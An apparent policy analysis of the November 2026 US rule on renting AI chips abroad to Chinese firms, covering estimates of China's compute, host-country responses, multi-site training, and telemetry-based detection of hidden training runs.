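| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Simulation based on known projects, with an allowance for undiscovered ones |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Reported shipments, adjusted for each chip's speed |
| Legally imported | About 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales estimates, largely from Epoch AI |
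| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1.345 million | Simulation based on reported cases |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | Sum of the above |

A second ChinaTalk writer, who hadn't seen these figures, also arrived at about 2.8 million by working backward from the computing needed to train and run China's models. The agreement is encouraging, but the ranges are so wide that it could be luck. The measure also undervalues chips that are better at running models than at training them. Nvidia's H20, designed for China, has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for answering users' requests because of its memory bandwidth.

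The Institute for Progress made a larger estimate in October 2026, which 정 summarizes. It expected China to have the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s at the end of 2026, with 24% rented abroad and 22% smuggled. That is about 1.1 million rented, close to ChinaTalk's figure, and about a million smuggled, more than twice ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) falls between the two smuggling estimates, with a median of 660,000 smuggled through 2025 and a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

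The amount rented could also be much higher. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 H100 equivalents, the figure IAPS cites, and about 9 million. The upper bound is the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents that major American cloud providers hold, minus what American AI laboratories rent. This is the most that Chinese companies could be using, and nobody has shown that they use close to that much. Still, the best available estimate is about a million, which makes rental one of China's two largest sources of computing.

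### Could Chinese chips fill the gap?

Opponents of restriction say it would push Chinese companies toward Chinese chips and strengthen the industry the United States wants to hold back. China's chip makers are growing. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 86% more than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Nvidia's shipments there fell 44% to 678,000, leaving it with 34% of the market to Huawei's 28%.

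All of that growth came before the November rule, while Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips abroad without a license, so open access did not stop China from building its own industry. Restrictions on chip sales may have helped that industry grow, but the Chinese government helped it too. Chan testified to a House committee that China was "aggressively pursuing semiconductor self-sufficiency", and the government will probably continue to do so whether or not Chinese companies can rent chips in Malaysia.

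IDC's figures also count chips rather than computing power. By ChinaTalk's conversions, Huawei's 910B has about a third of the computing power of an H100, and its 910C has about three-quarters. Depending on the mix, 572,000 of these Huawei chips would equal between 190,000 and 440,000 H100s. At the same rate, a full year's total would equal up to about 880,000 H100s.

Estimates of production are lower than IDC's shipment figures. In an essay for the Hudson Institute, Feith cites an Institute for Progress forecast that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, which is ChinaTalk's estimate for the B200, Huawei would make the equivalent of 155,000 to 400,000 H100s. Older stock may explain part of the difference from IDC's figures, since SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor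 research firm, once described a reserve of TSMC-made silicon that Huawei was using up.

Even the highest of these figures is much smaller than the rental market. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected the computing that China rents abroad to reach 2.8 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. Huawei would need more than three years to replace that at 880,000 a year, and 18 years at the low end of the production estimate. Huawei's chips already have buyers, so the replacements would have to come from additional production.

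Huawei's main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and more customers would not solve it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations says that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure, since a hundred times 4% would be four times Nvidia's 2026 output.

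Some signs point to faster progress too. Huawei says its Ascend 960DT training chip will be available in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, according to ServerNews. In an older report, SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would raise its advanced capacity from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. The substitution argument is much stronger for 2030 than for 2027, because new factories take years to build and investors will fund more of them if they are sure of customers.

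#### The H200 sales

Another possible substitute is the H200, which the United States has allowed some Chinese companies to buy since December 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have arrived. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so these add less than 1% to the 4.6 million total. Sales would have to be far larger to replace the chips that Chinese companies rent. The low sales also show that Beijing and Chinese buyers do not take every American chip on offer, although people who make the market-share argument tend to assume they do.

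#### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers' accounts suggest that they have no ready substitute for overseas computing. According to 정, Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses overseas computing, because Chinese chips cannot meet its needs. Z.ai has had difficulty with GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November 2026. These accounts come from press reports, and a company that wants permission to import chips has reason to stress its shortage. Z.ai's difficulty also came too soon to measure the rule's full effect.

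Money also limits Chinese developers. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* finds that China invests only about 15–20% as much as the United States in AI infrastructure. Some Chinese developers therefore could not afford as many chips as their American rivals even in an open market.

### Two paths to 2030

Rhodium Group has modeled how far American computing power would exceed China's under two policies. Under one, the United States lets Chinese companies rent computing power, but only through large American cloud companies. Under the other, it strictly enforces controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. The results for 2030 depend heavily on Chinese chip production.

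| US policy | US lead if Chinese output grows slowly | US lead if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Access through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

The controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns. The substitution argument changes this outcome only if the controls themselves cause the rapid growth in Chinese output. In the strongest version of the argument, they do, and open access would have kept Chinese output low. The American lead in 2030 would then be five times under either policy, but the controls would leave China with a much stronger chip industry for the years after. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, likewise thinks that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

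The model doesn't isolate remote access, because the strict policy also covers H200s and smuggling. It also doesn't describe the world before November 2026. Rhodium Group treats ending smuggling and unregulated remote access as a condition of both policies, so neither represents the open market Nvidia would prefer.

### Telling a slowdown from a shift

The Institute for Progress's October forecast is a useful baseline because it assumed that earlier trends would continue. It had China's total computing power rising from 4.6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later. If Chinese companies lost all 2.8 million of their rented H100 equivalents and replaced none of them, they would end 2027 with 6 million, which is growth of 30% for the year instead of 91%. Actual growth should be somewhat higher even if the rule works, because the rule allows small rentals and exempts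 recommender systems.

A total near 6 million, or a rise in the price Chinese developers pay for computing, would be good evidence that restriction had slowed China. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that these developers already pay about 60% more in China than they would without US controls. That premium should grow if they cannot find other suppliers.

A total near 8.8 million, with far fewer Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia, would mean that demand had mostly moved. The consequences would depend on where it went. If Huawei and SMIC produced much more than forecasters had expected before the rule, the substitution argument would look right. If Chinese companies rented in Virginia instead, Nvidia would keep the sales and the US government would know more about the customers. If smuggling increased, the United States would have lost the ability to switch off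 the chips those companies were using.

The quality of Chinese models is a less reliable sign. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress estimates that the US has about 16 times as much training compute, yet leading Chinese models lag by only about six and a half months. The institute attributes the short lag partly to distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could grow to nine months, and names both export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. A longer lag in 2027 would therefore not show which of the two had worked.

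## The claims of the countries that host the data centers

Supporters and opponents of open access mostly argue about what serves the United States. The governments of the countries that host the data centers object instead to US control over whom those data centers may serve. These governments approved the sites, supply the land and electricity, and could shut the buildings down. Yet since November 2026, a Malaysian company may need Washington's permission to serve a customer that Malaysian law allows it to serve. CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026) describes the requirement as covering data centers worldwide.

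The complaint has a sound legal basis. A state normally has the strongest claim to regulate what happens on its own territory, and in such a deal neither the provider nor the customer is American. Washington bases its claim on the chips being American. It can reply that nobody forced the host to accept them and that American chips have always come with conditions. That argument is persuasive for chips delivered from now on, but weaker for those that arrived while BIS's published opinion was that its rules did not cover renting out computing power.

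### Malaysia

*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, 35.2% of all the investment it approved. Its 117 data center projects could together draw about 23,500 megawatts.

Approved projects may never be finished, and some of this capacity was speculative. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators had signed up for large amounts of electricity to lock in the price, with half of it reserved for Chinese clients. The former manager thought up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the new rules. Some of it might not have been built even without those rules.

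The government has reason not to offend either side. American investors accounted for about RM60 billion of the approved total across all industries, and Chinese investors for about RM38 billion.

On November 18, Malaysian Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said operators should comply with the US restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he asked Washington the same day to explain the licensing requirements and what they meant for data centers that serve third parties. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, the ministry directed operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven.

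On December 1 Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he asked the United States for the importers' names. A government can approve 117 projects without knowing who brings in the chips because approving a data center does not mean approving its tenants, who may bring their own servers.

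Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips made in the country by American companies go only to the United States. But he said it would not agree to stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own market. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents this as an answer to the new US restrictions, but Anwar was talking about manufacturing, while the November rule concerns where advanced chips go and who uses them. He therefore did not settle whether Malaysia would resist a US decision against a particular Chinese tenant. Johari's instructions to operators suggest that it would not.

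In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance US AI chips needed a Malaysian permit. The requirement gives customs officers a reason to stop a crate of chips bound for Shenzhen, but it does not cover remote use of servers in Johor, the Malaysian state with the most data centers.

### Singapore

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but promised "clear and firm" action against companies that use Singapore to get around them. The police therefore need an offense under Singaporean law, such as lying to a server company about who will use its machines. Wong Pei Ting (2026) reports in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that Singapore has investigated Megaspeed on that basis while working with US officials on enforcement.

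Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue, but only 1% of the chips are used there, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Most of the rest go straight to other countries. The prime minister thought Singapore could manage without that trade and was more concerned about the chips that local companies use.

Singapore has offered to help the United States with inspections. It arranged for BIS to check goods and documents at Megaspeed in June 2025 and says it can do so again. In return, it wants what its digital minister, Josephine Teo, calls "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng Wei Kai, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Teo discussed the rules with the head of BIS on November 17, and the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements.

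This is probably the best arrangement a small host country can get. American inspectors get into the building, but only with Singapore's permission, so Singapore keeps its legal authority. However, an inspection does not determine who may rent the chips, and Singapore has not said it would close a lawful account because BIS objected to the customer.

### Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

Less is known about how the other three governments see the rule, although their interests are fairly clear. In Indonesia, the closest thing to a statement of the country's case came from Indosat's chief executive, who said that American and Chinese customers face the same rules, but he was speaking for his company rather than the government.

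Thailand has approved a large TikTok infrastructure project. In December 2025, TikTok announced that it would invest more than 200 billion reais (about $38 billion) in a data center in Ceará, in northeastern Brazil. Neither country can easily treat Chinese customers as a minor part of the data center business.

The host countries' existing laws mostly deal with data. Indonesia requires public bodies to keep their data in the country in most cases, and Brazil's privacy law protects people there. A Chinese developer that brings its own training data to Jakarta can obey these kinds of rules without any official learning how many chips it has rented.

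### China

China's claim rests mainly on being the customers' home country. Its foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction means applying one country's law to conduct in another. The commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later, on the day the rule took effect, Trump and Xi had a friendly meeting in Shenzhen but left the dispute over AI chips unresolved, according to Michelle Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

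China already has a law for such disputes, State Council Decree 835, which it published on April 13, 2026. According to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), the decree concerns foreign measures that violate international law and basic norms of international relations, and that harm China or its citizens and organizations. Alibaba could easily show harm if it lost its rented chips. Whether the US rule violates international law is much more debatable, but Chinese officials would decide that.

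CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a legal commentary, lists what can follow:

- The authorities can publicly identify the foreign measure as improper.
- They can issue an order that prohibits compliance with it.
- They can put a company on a "Malicious Entity List".
- An injured party can sue for damages.

China has used these powers cautiously so far. The commerce ministry has issued its first blocking order, which forbids compliance with a foreign measure, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*. That order was about US sanctions, not chip controls.

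The US government warned American companies on November 30 about six Chinese decrees, including one that punishes firms for obeying US sanctions. *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (Stan, 2026) also describes Decree 837, which restricts the transfer of capital, technology, data and technical staff out of China. The four engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives took several of these out of China.

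Beijing replied that its measures are defensive and that companies obeying the law in China have nothing to worry about, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026). This assurance is of little use to companies that must also obey American law where the two conflict.

China weakens its objection to long-arm jurisdiction by practicing it. The rare-earth controls it announced in 2025 covered goods made abroad, and its Manus decision undid the sale of a Singaporean company. CTILS notes that Decree 835 itself expressly affirms China's extraterritorial jurisdiction for the first time. The United States is no more consistent, because it applies its own rules to American chips abroad but objects when China does the same with Chinese materials.

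### Who runs the data centers

A host country's claim depends partly on how much control it has in practice. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three levels of control: the territory where the data center stands, the nationality of the cloud provider, and the nationality of the chip supplier. A country can have strong control at one level but little at the others.

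The census counted cloud regions, which are locations where a provider offers its services and may have several data centers. It used the public websites of nine providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe. The New York Times reported the results in June 2025. American companies ran 87 of the regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Only 32 countries had a region with AI chips. Nvidia supplied most of the chips, so the third level, the chips' supplier, was largely American even where the first two were not.

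The census covers the big public clouds well but the rentals in Jakarta and Osaka poorly, because Indosat, Datasection and Megaspeed were not among the nine providers it included. It also counts a region with a few old chips the same as one with tens of thousands of new ones.

Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States, including when each was announced, how much it would cost and where its operator had its headquarters. US companies operated 18% of the projects, or about 140, which accounted for 48% of the total investment value. If both figures are right, the average US-operated project costs about four times as much as the average of the others.

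The weighting makes sense because an expensive data center usually contains more computing power than a cheap one. But announced investment includes land, buildings and power equipment, and companies sometimes announce more than they build. A sample drawn from public information will also miss projects that attracted no attention. The biggest weakness is that many of the projects had no identified operator. Some of the unidentified operators may also be American, so the 18% and 48% are first estimates and could change considerably as more operators become known.

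Even so, the finding weakens the idea that a country gains control of computing by hosting it. If an American company runs a site in Malaysia, the US government can give orders to the company without asking Malaysia. At Indosat's site in Jakarta, the US government has to rely on the third level, the chips.

### Territory under someone else's law

Some governments separate territory from jurisdiction on purpose. Estonia keeps copies of important state records in a "data embassy", its part of a government data center in Luxembourg, so that it could keep operating if an attack disabled its systems at home. Under an agreement the two countries signed in 2017, Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian part without Estonia's consent.

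Saudi Arabia has proposed something similar on a commercial scale. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, published for comment in April 2025, describes three kinds of site:

- In a *private hub*, a foreign government runs a data center for its own use under its own law.
- In an *extended hub*, a company runs the site under the law of a foreign country that has an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- In a *virtual hub*, a provider stores customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign country, and Saudi courts help to carry out that country's court orders.

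Under some arrangements, the host country gives up some of its power to search a data center in the hope of attracting customers who would otherwise stay away. A regulator looking for a hidden user should be wary of these arrangements, because the host's own officials may no longer have the right to inspect the machines.

But Saudi Arabia can waive only its own law. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, needed US authorization for advanced Nvidia chips in November 2025. A Chinese developer renting those chips in a Saudi hub would still count as one from a country of concern under the November 2026 rule, whatever law Saudi Arabia had agreed to apply there.

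The European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services into tiers partly by who owns the provider, so having servers in Europe would not be enough to reach the highest tier. The concern about foreign ownership is realistic. In June 2025 an executive of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without French consent. The tiers would help a European ministry choose a provider that US courts cannot easily reach, but that provider would still be subject to US export rules if it used Nvidia chips, as it most likely would.

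### A license for a service the host allows

An invented example shows how these claims conflict. A Malaysian company owns 500 B200 chips in Johor. Since 2025 it has rented all of them to a developer headquartered in Shenzhen on a three-year contract. None of the seven blacklisted companies is involved, and the chips stay in Johor.

1. *American law.* The 500 chips have a combined 18 million TPP, above the threshold of 12 million. The company needs a BIS license by February 17, 2027.
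2. *Malaysian law.* Malaysia's permit rule doesn't apply, since nothing leaves the country. The minister has told operators to comply with the US restrictions, but an instruction from a minister is not necessarily a law that cancels contracts.
3. *The contract.* If the company cuts off the developer, the developer may sue in Malaysia. English courts, whose decisions often guide Malaysian judges, excuse a party from doing something illegal in the place where it has to be done. That place is Malaysia, where the rental is legal. The company would need a contract term that covered foreign export controls.
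4. *Chinese law.* If Beijing decided that the US rule was improper and prohibited compliance with it, the developer could also try to sue in China.

The company could avoid closing the account by reducing the developer to 333 chips, which stays below the threshold if the company has no other customers from countries of concern. It might find another tenant for the remaining 167 chips, which would earn about $4.5 million a year at the price implied by the Osaka contract, about $3.10 per chip per hour. The developer would keep two-thirds of its computing power but might still sue over the rest.

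If BIS refused a license and the developer insisted on all 500 chips, the company would have to choose which one to defy. It would probably obey the United States if it planned to buy more Nvidia chips, but it might not if it had finished buying and got most of its income from China.

Malaysia could make this choice easier by passing a law that requires operators to follow the US rule. The contract problem would then mostly disappear, because the rental would be illegal where it took place. But Malaysia would be enforcing another country's judgment about which customers are dangerous, and China could blame the Malaysian government as well as the operator. Anwar has said he would not accept broad limits on Chinese investors, which may explain why he has not proposed such a law.

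### What each government can compel

| Government | What it can do itself | What it needs others for |
|---|---|---|
| Host country | Cut the power, enter the site, order the operator to stop serving a customer | Identifying the real user; getting new American chips |
| Home country of the chips' owner | Give orders to the company, investigate false statements | Entering a site in another country |
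| United States | Refuse new chips, blacklist companies, punish American sellers | Entering the site; switching off chips already there |
| China | Order the developer to stop, to hand over information or to keep its staff and data at home | Keeping a foreign provider's chips available |

The host country has the most direct power over the machines but usually the least reason to use that power. If Malaysia shut down a lawful data center, for example, it would lose investment and gain mainly American goodwill.

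China's position is also less equal than the table may suggest. It could probably stop its own companies from training overseas faster than anyone else could, since it can give orders to Alibaba directly, but it has shown little wish to do so while Chinese chips are scarce. It cannot make Nvidia supply a Malaysian operator that has followed Beijing's orders instead of Washington's.

### Blacklists and import restrictions

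Malaysia was preparing an advisory to data center operators within about a day of the US blacklisting Megaspeed, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026). Operators can easily act on a list of seven names, but the advisory is also easy to get around because a new company can take over the business of a listed one.

Forcing a blacklisted company out of a data center also risks making its chips harder to monitor. One of the seven, Speedmatrix, reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor owned by the Malaysian company YTL. If YTL stops hosting Speedmatrix, whoever has the chips could move them somewhere less visible, such as a warehouse.

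The Commerce Department says it will consider import restrictions, a more serious threat, against governments that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States is worth RM233 billion, according to The News International, nearly twice the data center investment that Malaysia approved in nine months. The figures measure different things, but they help explain why Malaysia was so quick to tell its operators to comply. Anwar's comment that Malaysia has "no other choice" if it wants to develop its chip industry supports this explanation.

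Carrying out the threat to restrict imports from Malaysia would hurt the American companies that make chips there for export. Anwar said Malaysia's task in the negotiations was to make use of those companies' role. Import restrictions would also punish the whole country for rentals that its government may not have known about, and they could push Malaysia toward Chinese investors.

The United States may not need the host country's help to slow new projects. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers, or lacking a clear way to comply with the US rules, could have trouble getting funding. Existing data centers are harder to control because their owners have already raised the money and installed the chips. The United States needs Malaysian officials to visit these sites and question operators, and Johari has said that the officials lack the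 importers' names. Giving him those names would cost much less than a trade dispute.

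## Whether computing can be counted when it is spread over sites and accounts

Malaysia would know from the importers' names who brought in the chips, but not how much computing any one customer gets from them. Every rule about use depends on that total, and the exemption for recommender systems also depends on what the computing is for. A provider can measure the use of its own machines quite well, but measurement gets much harder when a customer rents from several providers or when the law treats one kind of AI work differently from another.

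### The same rental, counted five ways

Suppose a developer in Shenzhen rents 600 H100s from each of three unrelated providers and runs them for four months at their full theoretical 16-bit speed. The table compares this with the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule and with 10²⁵ operations, the EU's figure for a single model.

| What the regulator counts | Amount | Over the threshold? |
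|---|---|---|
| Speed at one site | 9.5 million TPP | No |
| Speed at all three sites | 28.5 million TPP | Yes |
| Operations at one provider in a month | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Operations at one provider in four months | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Operations at all three in four months | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

A limit on speed is easy to apply because a provider can calculate the customer's maximum speed from the contract before the customer logs in. A running total better indicates what the customer could have trained, but someone has to decide when to reset it. If the count restarts every month, this developer never reaches 10²⁵ operations, even with all three providers combined. A company that uses 100 H100s for routine work will pass 10²⁵ after a little over three years if the count never restarts.

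A provider's records also leave out any computing a company does with other providers or on its own machines, Ansari notes. All three providers could therefore file honest reports and nobody would have the total. Whoever combined the reports would also have to recognize that three accounts belonged to one customer. In the hard-drive case, that would have meant connecting a Singaporean subsidiary with a Malaysian company.

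The developer knows its own total across sites and accounts. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent way to check them. Those figures are a weak basis for enforcing a limit, because a developer that wants to stay under it has a reason to underreport.

### Training one model at several sites

Counting each site separately matters more if a developer can combine the sites to train one model, which was very hard until recently. In ordinary large-scale training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and uses its own batch of data to calculate a correction to the weights. The groups then average their corrections before any of them takes the next step.

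Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows that training a model with 671 billion weights over a home connection, with an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, would take about 5,000 years. Exchanging one correction to the weights would take about eight days.

A method called DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) has the sites exchange results much less often:

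1. Each site starts with the same weights and trains on its own data for a fixed number of steps.
2. It subtracts its new weights from the starting weights and sends the difference.
3. A coordinator averages the differences from all *M* sites: average change = (1 ÷ *M*) × sum of (starting weights − site's new weights).
4. The coordinator uses the average to update the shared model and sends it back to the sites.

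According to Epoch AI, sites have taken up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. Developers can also send each number less precisely. For a model with 70 billion weights, sending a full 16-bit update over a link of 5 gigabits a second takes 224 seconds. If each training step lasts 10 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, the chips sit idle about 96% of the time. Exchanging every 100 steps cuts the idle time to 18%, and also reducing the updates to 4 bits per weight cuts it to about 5%.

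The bottleneck may matter little to a company that can lease fiber between data centers. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated a 1,000-kilometer link and found that training needed only about 5 bits per value and could tolerate an outage in 2% of the exchanges. At the simulated speed, one wavelength of light in the fiber would carry an update for the 70-billion-weight model in about half a second. But those requirements come from a model with only 22,000 weights, and Reddy could not establish how much precision a language model needs late in training.

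*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a newer version to train a model with 12 billion weights across data centers in four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In separate comparisons, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training. The technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of quality in models of up to 9 billion weights when the chips were split into eight groups.

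Smaller organizations have trained larger models over the ordinary internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these models and compares it with two earlier ones. The operation counts in the table are estimates from the usual rule of thumb, 6 × weights × tokens of training text.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s |
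| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | — |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 160 B200s |

Spreading a training run over many sites wastes computing because chips wait for data and the model may learn less from each operation. The waiting has become a small problem. TAO Daily's *Templar's Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed* reports that chips spent 94.5% of the time computing for Covenant-72B and 82.1% for INTELLECT-1. The loss in learning is less certain. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one group of chips to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing, and estimates very roughly that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing as a single site. Google's newer results suggest that the loss shrinks as models grow.

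Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. *ImportAI 449* calls it a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024, and reports that about 20 participants contributed eight B200s each. Those chips total about 5.8 million TPP, less than half the November threshold, so a Chinese company could have rented them all at one site without triggering the rule.

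Renters with thousands of chips at each site are a more serious concern. ChinaTalk argues that communication delays probably hinder them. Google's tests seem to weaken that argument, although they used a model with 12 billion weights, which is still far smaller than the largest models.

### When are two sites linked?

Under the November rule, the test for linked sites is whether they are networked to work as a unified whole. This test suits a large cloud company, which can see all its sites, but it is harder to apply when the customer connects the sites.

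According to Lidin and colleagues, each participant in Covenant-72B uploaded its compressed update to online storage for the others to download, so their machines never connected directly. If three unrelated data centers hosted such a run, their operators might not know of one another. Morrison Foerster notes that the definition includes "digital links". A broad reading of that phrase could treat almost any two data centers on the internet as connected, while a reading limited to networks that the operators run themselves would miss this kind of training.

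A minimum connection speed would not solve the problem. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI included a minimum of 100 gigabits a second in its definition of a large cluster, according to Ansari. The connections between Google's four regions were enough at 5 gigabits a second or less.

It would make more sense to count sites together when they work on the same model, whatever connects them. A provider might notice a customer sending out a large file at regular intervals, but a backup can look much the same. The chips don't have to match or take part for the whole run. Google mixed two generations of chips in one run, and in another of its experiments, a run that began with four groups of chips at times grew to 16 and finished in 62% of the usual time. Adding up everything one customer rents, linked or not, would avoid these questions, but it would require providers to share records.

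### What a provider can see without reading the data

Providers already record how many chips a customer uses, which type, for how long and how they are connected, because they need this for billing and maintenance. They can also measure electricity use and network traffic without reading the customer's files. From these records, they can infer something about the kind of work as well as its size. A big training run keeps thousands of chips working in sync for weeks, whereas demand for a chatbot rises and falls with its users' daily routines.

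Training also differs physically from inference, which means using a finished model. To answer a question, the chips run the model forward. To train it, they also work backward through the model to calculate how its weights should change, which takes about twice as much calculation as the forward run, and then update the weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) conclude in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training needs about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. During training in a large cluster, the chips also alternate between calculating and exchanging results, often about once a second, so the cluster's power use rises and falls in a regular pattern.

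Researchers have used these differences to build detectors. Ansari cites an early detector that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, when nobody was trying to hide the training. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, over 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200.

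In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of AI training in the electricity use of a whole data center, but only in simulated data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the work an operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different.

| Test | Main result | Hardest disguise |
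|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% of recordings classified correctly | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | 87% of runs caught within a day |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of training recordings flagged | Same result for all five disguises |

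A customer can hide training, but doing so makes it slower and more expensive. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. The one that worked best against the data center meter required 93% more computing in a small experiment, which would nearly double a customer's rental bill. Training on several chips at once was also harder to hide than training on one. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of multi-chip training, even when they disguised it.

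Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when few jobs are training. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly flagged about 3% of recordings of other work as training. Suppose a provider has 1,000 jobs running, of which 20 are training. The detector would catch nearly all 20 but also flag about 30 of the other 980, so most of its alarms would be false. Monitoring jobs for longer than the 30 seconds used in each recording should help, except when a job that isn't training keeps resembling one that is.

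Whether usage readings can be trusted also depends on who controls the machines. Indosat could trust its own machines' readings about a tenant. A regulator that suspected Indosat could not trust them, because Indosat could alter them, so the regulator would want its own meter. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory measurements that do not rely on the chip's own software. These measurements show patterns in how heavily someone is using the chip, but that falls short of identifying the job.

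Power readings are much worse at showing *how much* computing was done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. Based on measurements of Nvidia's A100, the worst case was 116% of the machine's maximum output at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use shorter numbers, which the chip processes faster. With the strictest additional checks, such as rerunning the declared work under observation, it fell to 5.9%. A regulator would do better to count chips and hours than to infer the number of operations from electricity use.

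### Telling a recommender from a language model

Under the November rule, a provider serving ByteDance needs to tell an exempt recommender system from a language model, but not training from inference, since the rule counts both alike. None of the four tests in the table measured how well recommender systems can be told from language models. Gargiulo and Kulp's AI workloads were all language models, and the inference jobs that Rahman and Tajdari describe are image recognition, language, speech and image generation.

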